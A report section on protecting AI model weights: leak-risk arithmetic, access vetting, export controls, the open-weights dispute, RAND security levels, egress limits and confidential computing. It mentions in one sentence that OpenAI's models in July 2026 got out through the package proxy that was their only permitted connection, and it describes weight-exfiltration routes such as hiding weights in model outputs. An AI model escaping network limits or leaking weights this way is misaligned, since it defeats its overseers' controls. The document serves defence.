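A simple formula shows why the number of holders matters so much. Let p be the chance that one holder leaks the weights within a year. The chance that this holder does not leak them is 1 − p. If n holders behave independently, the chance that none of them leaks is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is:

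1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 1%, a figure chosen for illustration:

20 holders: 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

100 holders: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

A developer willing to accept a 5% yearly risk could have only five such holders. Better vetting greatly reduces the risk. If it lowered p to 0.1%, 100 holders would give a yearly risk of about 10%.

The formula assumes that every holder is equally likely to leak the weights and that leaks are independent, but neither is quite true. A university where 40 students can read the weights is riskier than a company that keeps them on one locked server, so a developer should count the people and machines that will have access, not only the organisations. And if 20 laboratories store the weights with the same cloud company, they could all lose them in one break-in.

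If leaks are not independent, the yearly chance of at least one leak among 20 holders at 1% each could be anywhere from 1%, if they all leak in the same event, to 20%, if no two ever leak in the same year. The true value of p is a larger source of uncertainty. The formula is better for comparing release plans than for predicting leaks.

### Biological models and biomedical data

The case for choosing recipients carefully is strongest in biology, because a tool that helps to design a medicine may also help to design something harmful. In November 2024, for example, Google DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, but it gives the weights only to academics who apply and agree to non-commercial use. These terms protect the company's commercial interests as much as public safety.

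The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, let anyone download Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences. It trained the model without sequences from viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. This avoids the need to vet users, but a skilled user could fine-tune the weights on the missing sequences.

Managed access falls between these two. Developers publish the low-risk tools and check the identity and purpose of people who ask for the others. Biomedical researchers have shared sensitive human data this way for years, so much of the procedure already exists. For example, the US National Institutes of Health runs dbGaP, a database of genetic and health information. A researcher who wants data describes a project, an official at the researcher's institution co-signs the request, and a committee checks that the project fits what the volunteers consented to. Approval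 lasts a year and can be renewed.

The second signature would be the most useful part to copy for weights. It confirms where the applicant works and gives the developer an institution to hold responsible if the researcher leaves or breaks the terms. A gated page on Hugging Face provides neither. Yearly renewal would also remind laboratories to delete copies they no longer need, although the developer would have to trust that they had done so.

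UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million volunteers, has moved most researchers to a cloud platform where they analyse the data without downloading it. This is the secure environment in the table above, and it suggests that thousands of scientists can work this way.

The comparison has limits, because a committee that protects volunteers' privacy asks different questions and needs different experts than one that worries about pathogens. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding which advanced models developers should release and under what conditions. Until such a standard exists, one biology laboratory may restrict a model that closely resembles a model another laboratory publishes.

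### Export law on weights

Governments can also limit who obtains weights. The United States was the first to write a general export control on model weights, but has since removed it.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the rule on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. BIS said the new control covered the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", so it did not cover published weights. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* adds that the rule covered some weights produced abroad. BIS also warned US cloud companies to look for signs of diversion when they trained a model for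 the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then handed over the weights.

Nobody ever had to comply, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the main requirements took effect, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, formally rescinds the old one and deletes the entry for weights.

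The November rule requires exporters of advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will use the chips to provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. BIS's press release (2026) mentions only chips and servers. The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so its details may change.

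On 12 June 2026 the US government also placed export controls on two individual models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to stop all use by foreign nationals, including its own employees, and switched both models off for its customers. The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that it said made Fable nearly as capable as Mythos. Anthropic called the jailbreaks simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses.

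The government let some trusted US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Controls like these work only because the company keeps the weights.

The US government's voluntary review of new models, announced in August 2026, exempts open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). These releases are the hardest to undo. The government has also not restricted American companies' use of Chinese open models, though officials have discussed making companies disclose it, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

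The European Union seems to have no export control specifically for model weights. Its AI Act instead regulates models that developers offer in Europe, including open ones. Özcan and colleagues explain that the Act's voluntary code of practice advises developers of both open and closed models to take core safety measures before release. For open weights, the code asks developers to focus on safeguards before release, good documentation and warnings to later users. As an example of the paperwork, the *Apertus 1.5* developers published a summary of the training content, using the European Commission's template, and a document on transparency and copyright.

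China is moving towards the control that the United States has dropped. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a large model's weights and other core technology would need a licence if the model meets any of three tests: at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute, at least two trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking on measures such as performance or usage. No released Chinese model was thought to meet the first test, but four met the second, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and the third is vague enough to include many more.

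The treatment would depend on how a model reaches foreign users:

| Route | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |
| New open release of a covered model | Licence required, with automatic approval on registration planned |
| Deployment on the provider's own servers abroad | Counts as an export, but may qualify for automatic approval |
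| Weights licensed to a foreign customer | Licence required |

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's proposed export controls exclude APIs. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the commerce ministry on public technology and automatic licences. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) covers deployment abroad.

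The restrictions were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). However, a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies has applied since 16 October. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, lists licensing model weights abroad among the activities that require registration, and says the duty extends to exports already under way. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) warns that it is still unsettled which activities companies must register.

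Early signs suggest supervision more than a ban. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules are final.

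### The dispute over open weights

The case against publishing powerful weights is that nobody can recall them and anyone who holds them can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues add that users can weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for something harmless, and that standard tests often miss the change. They accept that no catastrophic misuse has occurred, but argue that waiting for proof of harm would mean acting too late.

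Supporters of open weights reply that closed models have drawbacks too. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models to analyse what intruders had done in the July 2026 attack on the company, safeguards blocked the work because it looked like an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. Vetted access for defenders could solve this, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

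More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter that month urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that openness helps people find and fix flaws. An outside researcher can test published weights without the developer's permission and repeat the test years later on the same model. With an API, the developer can refuse access, change the model or retire it. Several signatories have a commercial interest because they sell chips or cloud services used to run open models. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a second open letter from around the same time that called for control over the pace of AI development.

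A separate argument for making weights public is that many hosting companies can then offer the same model, and their competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* credits much of the success of Chinese models to this competition. It proposes that American developers regularly release capable open models in exchange for legal protection when they cooperate on security. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

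That condition makes the proposal similar to that of Özcan and colleagues, who want openness to increase only as developers demonstrate safety. The two proposals differ more on what should happen when the evidence is unclear. The Manhattan Institute is concerned first with leaving the market to China, while Özcan and colleagues are concerned first with a release that nobody can reverse.

The case for withholding a model depends largely on what researchers call its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of models already available. Withholding a model that is no better at hacking than five published ones protects nobody. But developers can use the same argument to justify a series of releases that each add a little risk, until the total increase is large. A fair assessment would therefore compare the model both with those available today and with a fixed level of danger.

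### How much time restriction buys

If others publish similar models, even a developer that never leaks anything only delays outsiders' access to such models. The delay seems to be shrinking. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In May 2026 Epoch put the lag at about four months.

A company that gives defenders four months' early access to a model that finds security flaws may help them repair widely used software before attackers have an equivalent. Four months is much less useful against dangers that take years to prepare for, such as a new pathogen, unless governments and laboratories use the time very well.

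The estimate describes general ability, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. Open developers may depend on closed ones, for example by training on closed models' answers. The lag also partly reflects decisions by a few companies to publish their best work. It would probably grow if China's new licences slowed those releases, or if the companies decided that giving models away was no longer profitable.

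A developer can combine the lag with the leak formula. With the same illustrative 1% yearly risk per holder, spread evenly over the year, the chance of a leak within four months is:

20 holders: 1 − 0.99^(20 ÷ 3) = 6%

100 holders: 1 − 0.99^(100 ÷ 3) = 28%

A developer that shares weights with 20 careful laboratories would probably keep most of its four-month lead. With 100 holders, the chance of losing part of that lead would be more than one in four.

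## Keeping weights from being copied out

A developer that doesn't share its weights still has to protect its own copies. Training runs save checkpoints, researchers take copies for experiments, and each data centre that serves customers needs at least one copy. RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to steal weights, and one of them is to find a copy that the security team has neglected or doesn't know about. That copy works as well as any other, so protecting the rest doesn't help if an attacker steals it.

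### Finding and reducing the copies

RAND illustrates the risk of neglected copies with ordinary data breaches. A thief stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept personal records of 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. Attackers got Uber's user data from backups in a less secure system that did not serve live customers. Better security on the main databases would not have prevented either breach.

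A developer should therefore start by listing every machine that holds weights, including those with backups, old checkpoints or compressed versions. It can find unlisted copies with the same file searches it uses to find unapproved models. It can then delete the copies nobody needs and keep the rest in a few central stores.

An internal registry can hold model weights, but every pull from it creates another copy. A developer should let only named training and production machines pull its most valuable weights, and have people use the model on machines that already hold it.

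A decoy can reveal that someone is looking for weights. The security team puts a fake weights file on a server that nobody has a reason to use, and gets an alert if anyone opens it. RAND recommends decoys, although it notes that many experts think they don't work.

### Five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and sorted protective measures into five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attackers it should stop. Each level includes everything from the levels below it. The table shows what each one adds for storing and using weights.

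| Level | Attackers it should stop | Storage | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption where practical; mostly in ordinary cloud data centres | Only relevant staff; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Servers only, never laptops; stronger encryption; a block on stray copies or regular searches for them | A physical security key for sensitive actions; logs that nobody can edit |
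| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central locations, on machines with no other use | Restricted software interfaces; two people approve changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate machines, with a hardware limit on how much data can leave | Special-purpose hardware at every outside connection |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, or tamperproof devices that cannot output the weights | Nobody works on the system alone; no way to recover a lost key |

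Insiders are one of the biggest remaining risks at RAND's SL2, because an authorised researcher can still read all the weights. SL3 is the first level meant to stop that researcher from copying them. At SL4, RAND assumes attackers know of many unfixed software flaws, so hardware has to enforce the critical limits. SL4 also includes confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside protected hardware.

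The higher levels also need more independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer is supposed to hold even if all the others fail. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

The levels were RAND's attempt to combine conflicting advice, and RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about whether the highest level's goal was possible. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

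### Using the weights without reading the file

Most work with a model doesn't require a copy of it. Someone who tests its answers only has to send text and read the replies. At SL3, RAND therefore bars even authorised staff from reading the weights file directly and suggests other ways to work with the model:

- Staff call a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed. For ordinary use, text goes in and text comes out. For training, one function runs the model forwards on an input and another works backwards to calculate how the input affected the result.
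- Staff run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server strictly limits how much data they can take out.
- Staff work freely with the weights in an isolated room, on computers with no network connection and no working ports, and cannot carry electronic devices in or out.

Reviewing the functions is hard because the ways they can leak weights are easy to miss. If a function returns a single weight on request, a program can call it billions of times and rebuild the model. An engineer can also extract weights through a function that lets users choose what the training process optimises, by writing a goal whose score reveals them.

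The option with limited output gives researchers more freedom, but the limit needs careful arithmetic. RAND suggests keeping total output below 1% of the size of the weights a year. It also suggests that each of up to 50 accounts might take out 1 gigabyte (GB) a month. These figures don't fit together for a model of 1 terabyte (TB):

50 accounts × 1 GB × 12 months = 600 GB a year

That is 60% of the model. One dishonest researcher would need about 83 years to take all of it, but 50 hijacked accounts could do it in 20 months. The company therefore needs a limit on the total across all accounts as well as on each account.

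RAND notes that many popular tools for debugging models and studying their internal workings need full access to the weights, so they don't work under any of the three arrangements. Researchers would have to rewrite those tools or work in the isolated room.

### How many people, and who must agree

For SL3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code with limited output, 50 use the isolated room and 20 make copies, with nobody having permanent access. The experts disagreed strongly about such numbers. Some said that weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

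The formula for leaks by outside recipients shows what is at stake. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, a figure chosen for illustration, and people act independently:

20 people: 1 − 0.999²⁰ = 2%

500 people: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39%

The calculation assumes that everyone with access could take the whole model. This is less true when people use restricted interfaces, so a company that has them can let more people work with the model at the same risk. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what people with access can do.

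Two-person authorization addresses a different weakness, the single stolen or misused account. For a full copy of the weights, RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, approve each request, and that the number of copies be fixed in advance. The request should specify the model's digest and the destination machine, so approvers know what they are agreeing to.

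Changes to the code that guards the weights also need a second person's approval, since anyone who can alter that code can remove the limits. RAND warns against emergency options that let an engineer skip this approval. At SL4, a change must also wait at least 24 hours before taking effect. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight.

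### How long a copy takes to leave

An egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a protected network in a given time, uses the size of the weights against a thief. The time needed to send a model out is:

time = size ÷ permitted rate

File sizes are in bytes and network speeds are usually in bits, so the size has to be multiplied by eight. For a 2 TB model:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 = 16 × 10¹² bits

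at 10 gigabits a second: 16 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds, or 27 minutes

at 1 megabit a second: 16 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 16 million seconds, or 185 days

Without a limit, the thief could finish before anyone read the first alert. The lower rate gives the security team months to notice, though the thief may not need all 2 TB and could finish sooner.

| What the thief takes | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
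|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB, the whole model at 16 bits | 27 minutes | 44 hours | 185 days |
| 500 GB, the same model at 4 bits | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 46 days |
| 200 GB, a tenth of the original | 3 minutes | 4.4 hours | 19 days |
| 35 GB, a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 28 seconds | 47 minutes | 3.2 days |

The 200 GB row follows RAND's advice to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, because a thief can compress the weights and part of a mixture-of-experts model may have dangerous abilities on its own. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies how compression makes theft easier and ranks strict upload limits among the simplest and most effective defences.

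A company can also turn the formula round to choose its limit. If it might take 30 days to notice a theft and wants to keep the thief below 200 GB in that time, the highest safe rate is:

200 × 10⁹ × 8 ÷ (30 × 86,400) = 617,000 bits a second

This is about 0.6 megabits, and it has to cover all outgoing connections together. With a separate limit on each server, a thief could send a different part of the model from each one. The company should also add up traffic over months, because a patient thief can avoid triggering any alarm that responds only to sudden increases.

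### Legitimate traffic, small models and physical drives

A company that sells access to a model has to send its answers to customers, and the limit must leave room for them. Suppose 10,000 people each receive 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token:

10,000 × 50 × 4 = 2 million bytes a second, or 16 megabits

An attacker who controlled the servers and could replace all that traffic with weights would copy out a 2 TB model in under 12 days. Customers would notice at once, so the attacker would have to hide the weights in a small part of the answers. Using 1% of the traffic, copying the 2 TB model would take more than three years, but copying a 35 GB model would take 20 days.

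A compromised server could hide pieces of the weights in the word choices of its answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate check that tests whether the model, running correctly, would have produced each answer. An egress limit can't detect the hidden data because it measures only how much data leaves, not what the data contains.

The strictest limits are hard to combine with a public service. As an example for SL4, RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves a protected installation in a year to 5% of the size of the weights. For a 2 TB model, that is 100 GB a year, or about 3,200 bytes a second. At the rates above, the installation could serve about 16 people at once. A company could run many installations, but an attacker inside 20 of them could copy a different 5% of the weights from each and have the whole model within a year.

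RAND's experts disagreed strongly about rate limits. Some called them extremely useful and possible without greatly disrupting legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to that work. The disagreement may arise because systems differ in how much data they need to send out. A research network that sends out only charts and test results could work under a low limit, while a popular chatbot could not. RAND says more research is needed to decide where to set the limit.

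Limits on outbound transfer rates do little to protect small models. At a rate where copying out a large model would take months, a 35 GB model takes days and an adapter of about half a gigabyte takes just over an hour, though the adapter is useless without its base model.

Someone who can attach a drive to the server can copy the weights without using the network. A portable drive that writes 1 GB a second could copy 2 TB in 33 minutes. RAND's physical measures therefore matter as much as its network limits. At SL3, anyone walking in from a public area should have to pass at least two locked doors or guards, and staff should regularly search the premises for unauthorised devices. SL4 bans phones and memory sticks near the machines and requires unused ports to be blocked.

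Networks that are disconnected from the internet still need these checks. RAND cites the security company ESET, which counted 17 families of malware that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. One of RAND's experts said that isolated classified networks made unintended outside connections about 300 times a year. At SL4, a company should therefore run a program inside the protected area that keeps trying to reach the internet, so that the security team finds an open route before an attacker does.

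The developer also has to move weights, for example when it opens a new data centre. At 1 megabit a second, moving the 2 TB model would take half a year, so developers usually use a separate route with its own approval, such as an encrypted drive under guard. A permanent exception to the network limit would be more convenient, but an attacker could use it too, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 with the package proxy that was their only permitted connection.

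None of these measures stops a competitor from training its own model on the answers it buys. More directly, an attacker could try to calculate the weights from a large number of answers. RAND's experts disagreed about whether this was easy or impossible for a whole model, though researchers had already recovered one part of several OpenAI models this way. Limiting the number of requests each customer can make slows both methods.

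### Anthropic's limits and two-party control

Few developers have described their protections in detail. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is one of the fuller accounts. Anthropic introduced the protections it describes with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, before deciding whether the model needed them.

An Anthropic employee who needs access to weights has to sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Taking over one account is therefore not enough to reach the weights, but two dishonest employees or one careless approver could still defeat the control.

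Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Its security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Before it could set the limits, the company had to find out how data left its network, and it says this work also helped it detect and respond to other problems. It expected to lower the limits over time and said it might eventually have to keep weights on isolated networks.

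Anthropic's announcement calls the limits "preliminary", and neither document gives the permitted rate. The company seems not to have published it since. Without the rate and the size of the model, an outsider can't calculate how long a theft would take.

The protections are also narrower than their name might suggest. "AI Safety Level 3" is Anthropic's own category, separate from RAND's SL3. It is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies, employees without access to the systems that process weights, and untargeted attacks by states. It leaves out state operations aimed specifically at the company. It also leaves out "sophisticated insiders", which includes anyone who has permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access. These are the people best placed to copy the weights, and RAND's SL3 does aim to stop insiders.

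A critic argued in an online exchange that this exclusion could leave out tens or even hundreds of people, many of them at partner companies with their own interests. An Anthropic employee replied that the standard covers partners' staff who can physically reach the machines but aren't authorized to access the weights, and that theft by someone outside the standard's scope would still count as a security incident. The employee was giving a personal impression and did not know every detail of the checks on partners.

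Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including approval by several people, background protections against insiders and access logs. The exchange did not settle how many people at those partners have authorised access. The company could answer much of the criticism by publishing that number for itself and each partner.

### Standards since 2024

RAND's 2024 report is still a common reference point, but it was written before the most capable models could find and exploit software flaws largely on their own. Nevo, who co-wrote it, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI will increasingly help attackers who have few resources, and proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

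Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have begun to turn Security Level 5 into a standard for data centres. They want it to suit particular uses, allow regular updates and interfere with researchers' work as little as possible. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people are contributing to the wider project, including decision-makers at AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. Their involvement makes the standard more likely to be practical, though some of their employers would have to pay to implement it.

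In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapted the five levels to the methods behind a model. The researchers point out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a valuable technique. An egress limit can't prevent this, so they rely mainly on dividing knowledge among people who need different parts of it. A company that protected its methods only with its weight controls would miss most of the ways they could leak.

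NIST has also published a draft on security for AI data centres. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, the draft compares threats to these centres with existing protections and suggests basic improvements. The draft is guidance and does not itself create legal duties.

### Legal duties to secure weights

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum security level, cap on how many people can access the weights, or limit on outbound data, so a company could comply by publishing and following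 a modest plan.

Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or sooner if lives are at risk. Under the law's provision on weights, a theft counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury. A company might therefore have no duty under that provision to report a theft before someone is hurt or killed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows the Californian law and relies on published frameworks instead of detailed technical rules, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

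The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. Developers that sign it must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside groups not backed by a state.

Under the code, developers should also keep a secure internal registry of every device and location where they store weights, encrypt stored weights, and limit how many people can access the weights without going through a hardened interface, such as one with output limits. A developer may use different measures if they achieve the same goals. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

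## Sending weights that only approved hardware can decrypt

Egress limits and access rules protect weights on machines that the developer runs. For customers that need the model on their own machines, the developer can send encrypted weights and release the key only to hardware that proves what software it is running.

### Why encryption stops helping when the model runs

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. It protects weights on a stolen drive or a tapped network. But a GPU needs the actual numbers to calculate an answer, so the machine has to decrypt the weights first. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for large language models.

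On an ordinary server, the decrypted weights sit in memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists who or what might read them there: the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides one computer into several virtual machines), another customer on the same machine, or someone with physical access. The recipient's administrator controls most of these and can copy the memory or take the key. Ordinary encryption therefore protects the supplier against outsiders but not against the recipient.

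Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. It runs a program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. On current Intel and AMD servers, the protected area is usually a whole virtual machine, and the processor encrypts its memory with a key that the host system never receives. NVIDIA's recent GPUs extend the protection by encrypting data that moves between the processor and the GPU or between GPUs. RAND includes the technique in its fourth security level, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks it fourth in importance.

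### How the recipient's machine gets the key

The supplier needs evidence that the recipient's machine is running the agreed software inside a real TEE. Attestation provides it, in the form of a statement about the software that the hardware signs. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes one version of the process, the Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026. The steps are broadly the same in other systems:

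1. The supplier encrypts the weights and writes a policy that says which software and hardware may receive the key.
2. The recipient starts a protected virtual machine, and the processor computes a measurement, which is a hash of the software it has loaded.
3. The virtual machine asks the supplier's key service for a challenge, a random value that works only once.
4. The processor, and the GPU if the policy requires it, sign a statement that ties together the measurement, the challenge and a public key created for this launch.
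5. The key service checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates, confirms that nobody has revoked those certificates, and compares the measurement with the policy.
6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model's key with the launch's public key and sends it. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The encrypted file can travel by any route, since it is useless without the key. The challenge prevents the recipient from replaying an old statement, and the key service encrypts its reply with the launch's own public key so that nobody else can open it. If an administrator changes the serving program to save the weights to disk, the measurement changes and the key service refuses to release the key.

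All this depends on the signing keys in the hardware. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that each of the company's GPUs has a private key that is fused into the chip at the factory and never exposed to software.

Like a digest, a measurement does not show that the software is safe. If the approved serving program has a flaw that reveals memory to anyone who sends the right request, the recipient can exploit it without changing the program. Each updated build also has a new measurement, which the supplier has to add to the policy before the recipient can start the build. A supplier that is slow to do this could leave its customers running software with known security holes.

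### What the recipient's administrator can see

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what each party controls. For an administrator who runs the machines, it comes to this:

| Item | What the administrator can do |
|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | Copy or delete the file, but not read it |
| Decrypted weights and their key | Nothing through normal administrative tools |
| Prompts and answers inside the protected machine | Nothing through normal administrative tools |
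| Prompts and answers in the company's own applications | Whatever the company's rules allow |
| Power, network and storage | Switch the service off, block it or refuse to start it |

The arrangement also protects the recipient's data from the supplier, though less completely. The recipient sends confidential documents to a virtual machine that it may not be able to inspect. Attestation confirms that the machine is running the agreed software, but NVIDIA says the design does not protect against a malicious image from the model's supplier. NVIDIA expects the two sides to agree on permitted network connections and logging rules, and says some customers may still want to review the source code. A cautious recipient would also block every outgoing connection except the one to the key service.

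The list of uncovered threats includes two more that matter to suppliers: a dishonest or compromised administrator of the key service, who could approve a machine that should not have the weights, and physical attack.

Encrypted delivery suits customers who want to use a model, but researchers who need to examine its individual weights can do so only if the supplier approves software that allows it.

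### Closed models on customers' premises

Google's Gemini is the clearest example of a leading closed model that runs outside its developer's data centres. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Google offered a preview of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, its product for customers' own sites, running on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. The New Indian Express' *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (2026) reports that in July Google announced that Indian companies and public bodies could run Gemini entirely within their own infrastructure.

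VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) gives more detail on one version, a Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs sold by the hosting company Cirrascale. The server can work without any outside connection, and either Cirrascale or the customer owns it. Dave Driggers, Cirrascale's chief executive, said the model sits only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protection, the server shuts down, records the violation and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Customers who can never connect to Google get a new version of the model by exchanging the whole server.

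These claims come from the seller. VentureBeat goes further and writes that even physical possession of the server does not give access to the model, although NVIDIA's documentation excludes physical attack. The appliance may have extra defences, but there seems to be no published independent test of them.

Open-source tools are also adding encrypted delivery. Kliukovkin reports that KServe's developers have merged a feature that lets its storage initializer, which downloads models, recognise encrypted files and decrypt them inside a TEE. A company that receives encrypted weights still needs the signature check he proposed for the same program.

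The Weight Custody Manifest is at an earlier stage. OPAQUE says it has run the full exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two public clouds. But the public version uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key, and its 91 tests skip the GPU's cryptographic checks. Help Net Security points out that passing them confirms the program's logic but nothing about a particular machine. A supplier should repeat the full exchange on the hardware the customer will use, and include some attempts that ought to fail.

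### How much protection slows a model down

Published measurements of the slowdown range from about 1% to 40%, and much of the difference comes from software. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured throughput (tokens per second) on NVIDIA's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured how long users waited on the same GPU. Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200, and NVIDIA published its own figures for the B300.

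| GPU | Source | Measure | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Chrapek and colleagues | Throughput | 4–8% |
| H100 | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | Waiting time | About 21% for one model, 27–30% for another |
| B200 | Asad and Grunseid | Throughput, well configured | About 1–3% |
| B200 | Asad and Grunseid | Throughput, standard software | 30–40% |
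| B200 | Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| B300 | NVIDIA | Throughput | 1.0–7.5% |

The GPU calculates as fast as before. The delay comes from communication, because the processor sends the GPU its instructions through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer. In one test the serving software sent about 185 instructions for each step of text generation:

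185 × 12 microseconds = 2.2 milliseconds

The added delay is large compared with the 4.5 milliseconds a step took without protection, and throughput fell by a third. Bundling the instructions so that the processor sends them together reduces the delay. In a synthetic test, bundling a whole step reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04. Larger batches also help because they spread the same delay over more answers. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on NVIDIA's H200, and its attestation software added no further delay while the model was answering.

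With several GPUs, encrypting the data they exchange adds a second delay, which bundling does not remove. This delay accounts for the whole slowdown in training.

Configuration makes a large difference to the hardware bill. At 3% lower throughput, a company needs about 3% more GPUs to do the same work. At 35% it needs:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.35) = 1.54, or 54% more

Loading the weights also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 3.5 GB a second with protection and 51.6 GB a second without it. At those speeds, 140 GB of weights would take 40 seconds instead of about 3, a delay that hardly matters for a service that starts once a week.

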